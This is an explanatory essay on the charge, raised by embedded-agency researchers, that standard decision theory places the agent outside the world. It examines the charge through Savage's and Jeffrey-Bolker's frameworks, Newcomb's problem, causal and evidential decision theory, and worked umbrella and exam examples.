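# Does standard decision theory assume that the agent stands outside the world?

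## What the charge says and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Some researchers who study artificial agents say that its standard form wrongly places the agent outside the world she acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) draws the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he is not part of the game himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her body, her thinking and the choice she is about to make are all facts about that world. The charge is that standard decision theory fits Alexei, while people, robots and all other real agents are in Emmy's position.

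Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he can ask what each sequence of presses would produce and pick the best. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself. Emmy has no such function, because her actions are part of the world she is reasoning about. She will take only one of the actions she is considering, so it is unclear what she is comparing it with. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so the world can damage her, alter her or contain a copy of her.

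Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". In a model, a Cartesian boundary is a sharp line between the agent and the world, like the one between player and game, that only fixed actions and observations cross. It is named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

### States, acts and outcomes

To judge the charge one has to know what the theory contains, and a very small decision is enough to show most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella:

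| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 |

The columns are states, ways the world might be that the walker does not control. The rows are acts, the things she can choose. Each cell holds an outcome, what she ends up with. Her credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, written as a probability, and the utility of an outcome is a number for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences in the states. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The distances between the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10,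 she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

The table gives a probability for rain but not for the walker taking the umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6 in both rows, which makes sense because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

That second assumption causes trouble in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who concludes that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He mistakenly treats passing and failing as states with a fixed probability, like rain, when studying makes passing more likely. He needs to know how probable a pass is *if* he studies, and that "if" can be read in two ways.

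A barometer shows the difference between conditioning and intervention. Conditioning means finding the probability of one thing given that another is true, such as the probability of rain given that the needle is low. Rain is more likely when the needle is low, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather from it. The push is an intervention. It sets a variable from outside, which cuts the variable's links to its usual causes, in this case the air pressure. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their expected value conditional on the act being done, so it treats the act as a reading of the needle. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, which in many formulations means treating the act as the push.

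### Newcomb's problem

The student should study on either reading. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all of this.

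| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

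Nothing like this can happen to Alexei, because the game has no information about him beyond the buttons he presses. The predictor, by contrast, has learned something about the agent by other means and has arranged part of the world accordingly. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that this structure is fairly common. Employers guess whether a candidate will prove trustworthy, and parents guess what their children intend. If the stakes are high enough, such guesses create a problem of the same form even when they are only somewhat better than chance. For an AI system the guess could be far better, since the predictor might have the system's source code. Philosophers remain split on the right answer. Of the 931 responses to a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured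 taking one.

### Four versions of the charge

"Standard decision theory assumes that the agent stands outside the world" can mean at least four things:

1. The agent's own acts are missing from the events she has credences about.
2. The outcome has to be a given function of the act, in states that do not depend on the act.
3. The theory treats the choice as coming from outside the world's causes.
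4. The theory treats the agent's reasoning as unlimited, and as no part of the world it models.

Version 1 is about the probability missing from the umbrella table, that of the walker's own act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems safe), makes this charge against the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's set-up, acts and states are separate kinds of object, and only sets of states have probabilities. The walker can therefore believe to degree 0.6 that it will rain, but she can't have any degree of belief that she will take the umbrella. Yet people often have beliefs about what they themselves will do. Someone who forgets her umbrella three days out of four, for example, may well plan around that fact.

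Version 2 concerns two conditions that must hold before the walker starts to deliberate. Every cell of the table must already be filled in, and the states in the columns must stay fixed while she compares the acts in the rows. Alexei's game guarantees both conditions. For Emmy, suppose that her world contains a second robot with the same program and the same experiences. What the second robot will do looks like a state, since she can't move its arm. But it will do whatever she does, so it can't stay fixed while she compares her options. Giving Emmy credences about her own acts could repair version 1 without solving this problem.

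Version 3 brings in causes. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to tell him to hire it on the grounds that, if he did, he would be immensely rich. When people ask what would follow from a choice, they reason forward to its effects and ignore what would have led to it, as though the choice had reached into the world from outside, even though everyone knows that choices have causes. Schwarz finds this puzzle in the ordinary practice of judging what someone ought to do. If he is right, the problem is not peculiar to decision theory, though some theories build it into their equations. In the form of causal decision theory that Everitt and colleagues use, a hidden state of the world influences the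 act, and the calculation deletes that influence when evaluating the act.

Version 4 is about the agent's thinking. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any game he knows what every sequence of buttons would do, however long that would take to work out. Demski and Garrabrant's main example of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers.

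Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent much smaller than her world needs a different kind of reasoning from standard Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning starts from a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out the ones that the evidence contradicts, but such an agent can't store even one complete hypothesis. One could reply that every theory idealises, as mechanics does with frictionless planes. That reply would be enough if a real agent only had to carry out the ideal procedure roughly, but on their view she needs a different procedure. Whether she does is a question about learning and computation, so examples involving umbrellas or predictors can't settle it.

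These complaints need separate verdicts because a framework can avoid one and remain open to another. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory is the clearest case. Jeffrey treated acts as propositions, which are true or false, like "it rains", so the agent can have credences about them and version 1 does not apply. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the theorem behind his theory requires the agent to have preferences over a set of propositions in which every one divides into finer ones without end. No brain or computer holds such preferences explicitly, so a critic can still press version 4. Causal decision theory also avoids version 1 by allowing an agent to have credences about her own acts, but its use of interventions leaves it open to version 3.

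Critics differ on which theories they call dualistic. Demski and Garrabrant write that dualistic assumptions "show up all over our current best theories of rational agency". Everitt and colleagues class Savage's theory as dualistic but both evidential and causal decision theory as non-dualistic. These views may be compatible, because they rest on different criteria. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the model lets the world hold information about the agent beyond what her actions reveal. Demski and Garrabrant also consider the size of the agent's mind and her ability to reason about herself, and a theory can do well on the first criterion and badly on the others. It also matters whether the charge is aimed at a framework, which represents beliefs and desires, or a decision rule, which picks an act given them.

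### Who makes the charge and who answers it

Most people who make this charge work in agent foundations, a field that tries to describe mathematically what an agent is and how it should reason, largely out of concern for the safety of future AI. Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation with that aim. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the field, states the charge very broadly, claiming that real agents lack the Cartesian boundaries that "much of philosophy assumes".

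The charge also appears in the mathematical theory of AI. Everitt and colleagues grant that the dualistic model is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but object to using it for agents that are part of their environment and computed by it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, in the sense that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy (its rule for choosing actions). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a learning agent that is part of the universe it predicts and uses conditioning to estimate the consequences of its own actions.

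The answers come mainly from decision theorists in philosophy. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, quotes Jeffrey's remark that "the human agent is taken to be part of nature", and adds that the choices decision theory studies don't have to be free from causes. They only have to depend in the right way on the agent's beliefs and desires, as a hiker's left turn at a junction does and a fall from a helicopter does not. He also points out that designers of AI systems use decision theory while assuming that an agent's internal structure and inputs make its actions predictable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theory needs an uncaused chooser, but it doesn't address the complaint about unlimited reasoning.

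The two groups overlap, since Garrabrant helped to state the charge and later co-wrote a paper for philosophers about how to draw the boundary. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) defines a frame as a division of the world into an agent, who can freely choose among several acts, and an environment. Within any one frame the separation is as sharp as Alexei's, but the same world can be divided in many ways. In one frame, a corporation can be a single agent; in another, its sales and finance departments can be separate agents; and in a third, a personal assistant in the sales department can be an agent.

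## Savage from 1954: acts as functions from states to outcomes

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) starts with a person who has to act without knowing all the facts. Savage defines the world as "the object about which the person is concerned", and a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". These definitions leave the size of the world open. His examples range from one egg, which is either good or rotten, to the entire past, present and future of the universe. Another example, a dozen eggs, has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. An event is a set of states, such as the 12 states in which exactly one of the dozen eggs is rotten.

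An outcome, which Savage calls a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person. He remarks that outcomes could suitably be called "states of the person", in contrast to states of the world. His own terms therefore draw the distinction between person and world that critics object to.

In Savage's best-known example, a man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Savage defines an act as just such a pairing of states with outcomes, a function that assigns an outcome to each state. He sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same outcome in every state.

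This definition has the advantage of describing an act without including anything the agent is unsure of. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a berry that could be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If it is a blueberry, then eating it is an act of eating a blueberry, but she shouldn't evaluate it that way, because she doesn't know whether the description is true. Savage's function instead pairs the blueberry state with a pleasant snack and the tutsan state with poisoning.

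### Ranking every function

The umbrella problem has two states (rain and no rain) and three outcomes (wet, dry and encumbered, dry and unencumbered). Any of the three outcomes can go with either state, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 functions from states to outcomes. The walker can perform only two of them, the two rows of the umbrella table. One of the other seven leaves her dry and unencumbered if it rains and wet if it doesn't. Savage's theory requires her to have preferences over all nine.

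Savage needs the extra functions because he wants to derive credences from choices. To find out which of two eggs a man thinks is more likely to be good, Savage would offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If the man picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. In the formal theory, he prefers the function "a dollar if the brown egg is good, nothing otherwise" to the same bet on the white egg. To compare the probabilities of any two events this way, the theory needs a bet on every event, whether or not anyone would ever offer it.

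Savage then lays down seven postulates for a rational person's preferences. The first is that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences are transitive. The second comes from what he calls the sure-thing principle. In his example, if a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican candidate will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event doesn't happen, a rational person's preference between them must depend only on their outcomes when it does.

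Under the third postulate, learning about the state never changes the order in which she ranks outcomes. Savage tests this on a man choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. The man prefers the bathing suit, but would change his mind if he learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replies that owning a bathing suit isn't a proper outcome, but a refreshing swim with friends is, and so is sitting on a beach twiddling a new racket while they swim. He states the postulate using constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out that the derivation also assumes that every outcome has a constant act that delivers it. This assumption is missing from Savage's list of postulates, and they call it highly problematic.

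Under the fourth postulate, the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on. Under the fifth, she prefers at least one outcome to another. The sixth allows her comparisons of probability to be turned into numbers. If she thinks rain is less likely than snow, she should be able to flip a coin so many times that she still thinks "rain, or this exact sequence of heads and tails" is less likely than snow, whichever sequence she picks. This requires infinitely many states, so the umbrella table can't satisfy it alone and has to be part of a larger world that contains something like the coin. The seventh postulate extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

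Savage proves from these postulates that exactly one assignment of probabilities to events fits the agent's preferences. He also proves that there is a utility function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The numbers in the umbrella table could therefore come from the walker's preferences alone. Her utility of 5 for being dry and encumbered means that she is indifferent between that outcome for certain and an even gamble between getting wet (0) and walking dry and unencumbered (10).

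### Where the agent is missing

The umbrella problem has four events: rain, no rain, the event containing both states, and the empty event. The walker's acts are not among them, because an act such as taking the umbrella is a function from states to outcomes, while an event is a set of states. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, identifies this as the point where both evidential and causal decision theory depart from Savage.

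Savage's theory lacks probabilities for the agent's acts, and it also lacks overall probabilities for outcomes that depend on those acts. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, the philosopher Edward Elliott argues that people can have credences about both, which is a problem for anyone who uses Savage's theorem to say what credences are. The walker may think it fairly likely that she will get wet today. Savage's theory has a probability of her getting wet for each act, 0.6 if she leaves the umbrella and 0 if she takes it, but no overall probability, because that would depend on how likely she is to take the umbrella.

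Savage couldn't have fixed this by adding the agent's act to the states, so that one state is "it rains and she takes the umbrella". Every act in his theory is a function defined on every state, so the function for leaving the umbrella at home would need an outcome in a state where she takes it, and there isn't one. The missing credences about acts, which are version 1 of the charge, therefore follow from his definitions.

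Another repair would turn the functions themselves into propositions. Schwarz recounts in *Overlapping acts* that Jeffrey once suggested reading an act as a string of "if" statements. Leaving the umbrella becomes "if it rains she gets wet, and if it doesn't she stays dry and unencumbered". The philosopher James Joyce objected that if it does rain, her getting wet is enough to make this true. That would also be enough for a different act, on which she gets wet whatever the weather, so two acts that were supposed to be alternatives would happen at once. Joyce concludes that the proposal can't be correct, though Schwarz is puzzled that he takes the objection to be decisive.

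Version 2 of the charge concerns how outcomes depend on acts. Savage's formula for expected utility gives a state the same probability whichever act is being evaluated, which is why the student concluded that he shouldn't study. Huttegger says the formula requires the states to be outside the agent's control.

### Putting the dependence into the state

Savage noticed a related difficulty. The man making the omelet may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five, so he may not know what would happen if he broke the sixth egg into the bowl. Savage's answer is to distinguish four states, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet. Whatever the man doesn't know about the outcome of an act goes into the description of the state. Savage thought it obvious that "this solution works in the greatest generality", though he allowed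 that a full analysis might not be trivial.

Taken to its limit, this idea makes each state itself a function from acts to outcomes, specifying what every available act would lead to. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, finds the construction in Gibbard and Harper's work on causal decision theory, most precisely in their January 1976 working paper, and notes that it goes back to Jeffrey. The student has four such states: he would pass whatever he did, he would fail whatever he did, he would pass only if he studied, or he would pass only if he didn't. Studying no longer changes the probability of any state, but it does change his outcome in two of them. If he puts enough weight on "pass only if I study", studying comes out best under the formula, as it should.

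The same construction works for Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is full or empty, and the agent takes one box or both, so there are four functions from acts to contents:

| State | Weight | She takes one box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full whatever she does | p | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever she does | q | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if she takes one box | w | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
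| Full only if she takes both | 0 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The weights p, q and w add up to 1. The last state gets zero because it would need a predictor who fills the box only for people who take both. If utility is measured in dollars, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000 × (p + w). Taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000 × p + 1,000, since she gets the extra thousand in every state but the million only if the box is full regardless of her choice. The p terms cancel, so taking one box has the higher expected value exactly when 1,000,000 × w is greater than 1,000, or w is greater than 0.001.

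So a very small credence that the contents depend on her choice is enough, and the probability that the box is full whatever she chooses makes no difference. Savage's framework can recommend either answer, so the dispute becomes one about w.

Causal decision theorists set w to zero because the contents are already fixed. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981) treats sentences of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen" as the ones that matter to a decision. On this account, w is her credence that the box would be full if she took one box and empty if she took both. Its value depends on how one interprets "would". If one holds the past fixed, the contents would be the same either way. But one can also say that if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and on that reading w is close to 1. The philosopher Kevin Dorst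 argues that followers of Gibbard and Harper must therefore either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears, or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of such sentences.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, p = 0.01, q = 0.01 and w = 0.98 give one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Evidential decision theory gets the same figures from conditional probabilities. But to reproduce its advice in Savage's framework, we have to assume the agent believes that the box is full *only if* the agent takes one box. An evidential decision theorist may not share that belief. She can agree that the contents are already settled and still recommend one box, because taking it is good evidence that it contains the million.

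Causal decision theorists also lose something in Savage's framework, because it can't represent an act as evidence about the state. They can agree that one-boxers usually find a million. With w at zero, that means "full whatever she does" is much more likely if the agent takes one box than if she takes both, even though the state doesn't causally depend on her act. The teaching notes *Lecture 3* put Savage's formula, which uses the plain probability of each state, beside Jeffrey's, which uses its probability given the act. The two formulas give the same values if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and every act is compatible with every state. In Newcomb's problem the independence fails, which is the whole reason people disagree about the case. Savage's agent can't express this failure because she has no probabilities for her acts.

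David Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory keeps the redescribed states and adds the missing probabilities. His states are dependency hypotheses, which Huttegger describes as propositions that capture all the relevant causal relationships. The agent has credences about her acts and about how they correlate with these hypotheses, but the hypotheses don't causally depend on what she does, so Savage's requirement about control still holds. Lewis also relaxed the requirement that each act have a definite outcome in each state. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that he denied there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have had, but thought there is a fact about the chances. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, but it would have had an even chance.

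Redescribing the states does not affect version 1. The state "full only if she takes one box" leaves open whether she takes one box, so her choice still isn't an event. Lewis's agent can have credences about her acts only because Lewis also let acts have probabilities.

It does much more for version 2. In the case of two robots with the same program, Emmy can now put her weight on the state in which the second robot does whatever she does, and that state stays fixed while she compares her options. The outcome's dependence on her act is no longer an obstacle, because the theory lets her write any such dependence into the state. But someone still has to supply the weights. Emmy will take only one of her actions, and Demski and Garrabrant asked what she is comparing it with. The new states presuppose an answer, since each specifies what would follow from acts she won't perform.

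### What the redescription costs

Savage's theorem still requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, and there are now many more states. In Schipper's example, an agent decides whether to own a firm, and each choice leads to either $100 or nothing. Two acts and two outcomes give four states, so the agent has to rank 16 functions. With three acts and three outcomes, there are 27 states and about 7.6 trillion functions.

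Many of these functions make no sense. In one of Schipper's four states, the agent gets nothing whether or not she owns the firm, yet one of the 16 functions gives her $100 in that state. Schipper calls such functions incoherent and finds that only four of the 16 are coherent. The game theorist Robert Aumann had complained to Savage about such functions in a 1971 letter, which Schipper quotes, giving the example "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". The mathematician Ethan Bolker also objected to ranking impossible prospects.

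Savage's method needs constant acts to rank outcomes, but under this construction every constant act is incoherent, because for any outcome there is a state in which no act leads to it. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the method would need the act "a million dollars, whatever the state". But in one state the opaque box is empty whatever the agent does, so nothing she could do in that state would get her a million.

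Schipper considers three responses to this problem and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. The first is to drop every state in which some outcome is out of reach. For the opaque box, this would delete "full whatever she does" and "empty whatever she does", the only two states a causal decision theorist thinks possible. The second is to keep all the states but rank only the coherent functions. Choices then cannot reveal how likely the agent thinks a state is if all her acts lead to the same outcome in it. The third is to rank the incoherent functions too, much as people sometimes sign contracts that contradict themselves, but then it is unclear what preferring an incoherent function would mean.

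Such rich states may also make the theory too accommodating. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on green, but would rather win it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". This violates the sure-thing principle, since adding blue to both bets shouldn't reverse the preference. Schipper builds 16 states, one for each combination of wins and losses on the four bets. He gives the three ordinary colours 30 balls each and adds one ball for a strange state in which the two popular bets pay and the two unpopular ones don't. The expected values become about $34 for red against $33 for green, and $67 for "green or blue" against $66 for "red or blue". One ball in 91 is enough to remove the violation, so whether someone breaks the sure-thing principle depends heavily on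 which states the theorist allows.

That raises the question of who chooses the states. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, note that real choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", don't come with a set of states. Their agent ranks simple programs such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google". If her preferences among these programs satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented by states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. The states, like her credences, are then part of how she sees the problem. This answers the complaint that someone must specify the states and outcomes for her before she can choose. It doesn't give her credences about her own choice, because she chooses between programs, and the tests in them, such as whether the broker recommends IBM, are questions about the world.

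### Aumann's states

In 1987 Aumann included the players' own choices in the states, which Savage's definitions rule out. Frahm (2018) describes and criticises this model of games in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*. Each of Aumann's states specifies everything that any player could be uncertain about, including what each of them does. Each player has probabilities over the states and some private information, and her choice can depend only on that information.

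For example, two drivers meet at a crossing with a traffic light. In one state, the first driver has a green light and goes while the second waits. In the other state, their roles are reversed. If each state has a probability of one half, then "the first driver goes" is an event with a probability of one half, which deals with version 1.

But suppose the first driver sees green and asks whether she would do better to wait. The model has no state in which she waits at a green light, so to evaluate waiting she has to keep the second driver's choice fixed and replace her own. In Frahm's terms, her own strategy is a control variable and the other players' strategies are state variables. This is reasonable for the drivers, because the second driver responds to the light and not to her. It isn't reasonable for the two robots, because they make the same move in every state of their world, and changing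 one move while keeping the other describes something that neither robot thinks can happen. Aumann's model gives the agent credences about her own choice, but again treats that choice as separate from the world when she considers an alternative, which brings back Version 2.

Frahm's own objection is that the outcome of a choice may depend on more than the choice and the state. In a story he calls "Angels & Demons", an omniscient being flips a coin. After heads it offers a fortune for choosing an honest life, and after tails it offers one for choosing a dishonest life. It pays only if the person would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Someone who picks the rewarded option each time therefore never gets the fortune, while someone who would choose the same life either way gets it half the time.

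Frahm argues that strategic games with imperfect information all violate the same condition, that the consequences of a choice made on one piece of information must not depend on what the player would have chosen on another. This is a convincing objection to judging choices one at a time, but it is less of a problem for Savage, who wanted people to choose a whole plan at once. If the acts are the four plans for what to do after heads and after tails, and the states are heads and tails, then every cell of the table has a definite outcome and the coin doesn't depend on the plan. Frahm agrees that one can still rank whole strategies this way.

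### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage calls this way of choosing the "look before you leap" principle. Taken to its extreme, it would have a person survey every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous", and says that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. So people work with small worlds, which ignore most distinctions between states. A state of a small world, such as "the brown egg is rotten", corresponds to a large set of states of a larger world. The largest is the grand world, in which a person makes only one decision, about how to live.

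One can reply to the whole charge that Savage's theory was meant only for small worlds, where treating the agent as separate is a harmless approximation. The walker's states leave out her choice, but they also leave out the colour of her umbrella, and neither has anything to do with whether it will rain. The economist Ken Binmore has argued that the theory should be restricted to small worlds.

This seems right as a defence of most ordinary uses of the theory. The approximation is harmless in the umbrella case because whether it rains is independent of whether the agent takes an umbrella. More generally, separating the agent from the world is safe when the world holds no information about her that bears on her outcomes. Even a small problem can fail this condition, as Newcomb's problem does with only two boxes and one choice. The defence therefore offers little help to someone worried about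 a predictor who has read an AI system's source code, since it concedes that the theory was not meant for such cases.

Savage writes that any claim to realism in his book depends on small decisions reproducing the mechanism of the grand one. His example is Jones, who is deciding whether to buy a convertible. In the small world, owning the convertible is a definite outcome, but in the grand world its value depends on further facts, such as whether Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm. Savage shows that this dependence can distort the credences his theorem produces.

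A simple case of his construction uses a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0 and 1, and prizes whose real value is proportional to the number where it stops. A person who bets sensibly on the pointer will satisfy all seven postulates. But the theorem will give a probability of 1/4 that it stops in the left half, when her credence is 1/2. The theorem's figure is lower because prizes are worth less on the left, not because she thinks the pointer is less likely to stop there.

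Savage thought that people would seldom fall into this trap, since the numbers drawn in a lottery, for example, ordinarily don't affect what a car is worth to the winner. But he could not find a test for it without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he called that a "ground for caution". The boundary between agent and world raises the same problem. To know that it is harmless in a given small world, one has to know how the agent's choice is connected to everything the small world leaves out.

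The grand world does not remove the boundary either. If its states were complete histories of the universe, as in the largest of Savage's examples, each state would already specify what the person does. Each of his acts would then have to assign outcomes even to states in which he does something else, the same problem the walker had when she tried to add her own act to the weather. Savage's stated worry about such a world was that it is too vague. A more basic difficulty is that, under his own definitions, the states have to leave out the person's choice however large the world becomes.

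## Jeffrey and Bolker from 1965: the agent's acts as events in the world

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey included the agent's choice in the description of the world. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has credences and desires about all of them. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), Jeffrey contrasts Savage's agent, who ranks functions, with the agent in his and Ethan Bolker's theory, who ranks propositions about a world in which he is part of nature and "his acts are thus ingredients in states of nature". Schwarz quotes this passage from a 1992 reprint. In the same essay, Jeffrey complains that Savage and two later theorists treat man and nature "dualistically", and he argues for a "fully holistic or naturalistic position". He made version 1 of the charge in nearly the same words 45 years before *Embedded Agency*.

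Jeffrey's online chapter *Decision* takes what he calls "a naturalistic view of the decision-maker". His example is a woman who could try to get $1,000 by working or by stealing, and who cares which she does. He splits each state in which she gets the money into one where she works for it and one where she steals it. Each point in the resulting space then specifies both what she does and what the rest of the world is like.

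Savage's definitions rule out states that specify what the agent does, because each act must have an outcome in every state. Jeffrey's options don't have to meet this requirement. An agent who chooses to steal makes the proposition "I steal" true, and given that proposition, the states in which she works instead have probability zero.

### One algebra

A proposition can be thought of as a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. Jeffrey's propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B belong to the collection, so do "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". A single probability function covers all of them. Suppose the walker leaves her umbrella at home three days out of four, whatever the weather. Her credences and desirabilities (Jeffrey's word for utilities) are then:

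| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | credence 0.15, desirability 5 | credence 0.10, desirability 5 |
| She leaves it at home | credence 0.45, desirability 0 | credence 0.30, desirability 10 |

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given that the proposition is true. If E₁, E₂ and so on are any set of alternatives of which exactly one must hold, then

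des(A) = P(E₁ | A) × des(A and E₁) + P(E₂ | A) × des(A and E₂) + …

Leaving the umbrella has a desirability of (0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 10) / 0.75 = 4, and taking it has a desirability of 5. Savage's formula gave the same values, because the weather is independent of what she does. But the same calculation also works for the columns, giving rain a desirability of 1.25 and no rain a desirability of 8.75. As Jeffrey says, people can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one while knowing that they can't affect the weather. The table also includes the walker's credence that she will get wet today, 0.45, which Savage's theory could not supply.

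This theory has no final outcomes. One of Savage's examples of a proper outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that a swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. In Bolker's version of the theory, possibilities can be divided this way without end, because its algebra is atomless, meaning that every proposition in it divides into finer ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this assumption with the example of a coin. "I take the umbrella" divides into a case where the coin would land heads if tossed and a case where it would land tails, each of those divides again on the next toss, and so on.

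The alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on can be chosen freely without changing the answer. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance and thinks that every reasonable theory of choice must have it. It lets the student who concluded that he shouldn't study keep "pass" and "fail" as his alternatives, without having to look for states that his studying doesn't affect. If passing is worth 10 to him, studying takes away 1, and he thinks he will pass with probability 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't, then studying has a desirability of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7 and not studying has a desirability of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study.

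Partition invariance also helps with the problem of small worlds. According to Joyce, Savage's formula is sure to be right only when the outcomes are detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. On that formula, Jones, who was considering a convertible, would have to work out where he will spend his vacation before he could value owning the car. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of owning the car is already an average over the vacations he might have.

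### Two axioms and a theorem

So far the credences and desirabilities have been taken as given. Bolker, like Savage, wanted to derive them from preferences. He had his theorem before Jeffrey's book came out, and Jeffrey says in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the theorem made the book possible. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two propositions in the algebra other than the impossible one, and that her preferences are transitive and have no sudden jumps. It also relies on two further axioms.

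The axiom of averaging covers propositions that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, then "A or B" must rank level with both. For the walker, "I take the umbrella or I leave it" has a desirability of 4.25, which is between 5 and 4, and closer to 4 because she usually leaves it. Broome stresses that this is a weak requirement. Other theories require an agent to rank mixtures of two prospects at any odds, while the averaging axiom applies only to mixtures at the odds the agent already gives them. Unlike Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom also doesn't assume that the states are independent of her acts.

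The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose a traveller doesn't care whether her train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, but would hate it to be cancelled. Her credence is 0.7 for platform 1 and 0.1 each for platform 2 and cancellation. If she learned "platform 1 or cancelled", she would think the chance of cancellation was 1 in 8. If she learned "platform 2 or cancelled", she would think it was 1 in 2, so she prefers the first piece of news. If she had been indifferent between the two pieces of news, that would have shown that she thought the platforms equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whatever third possibility replaces cancellation, such as a free taxi.

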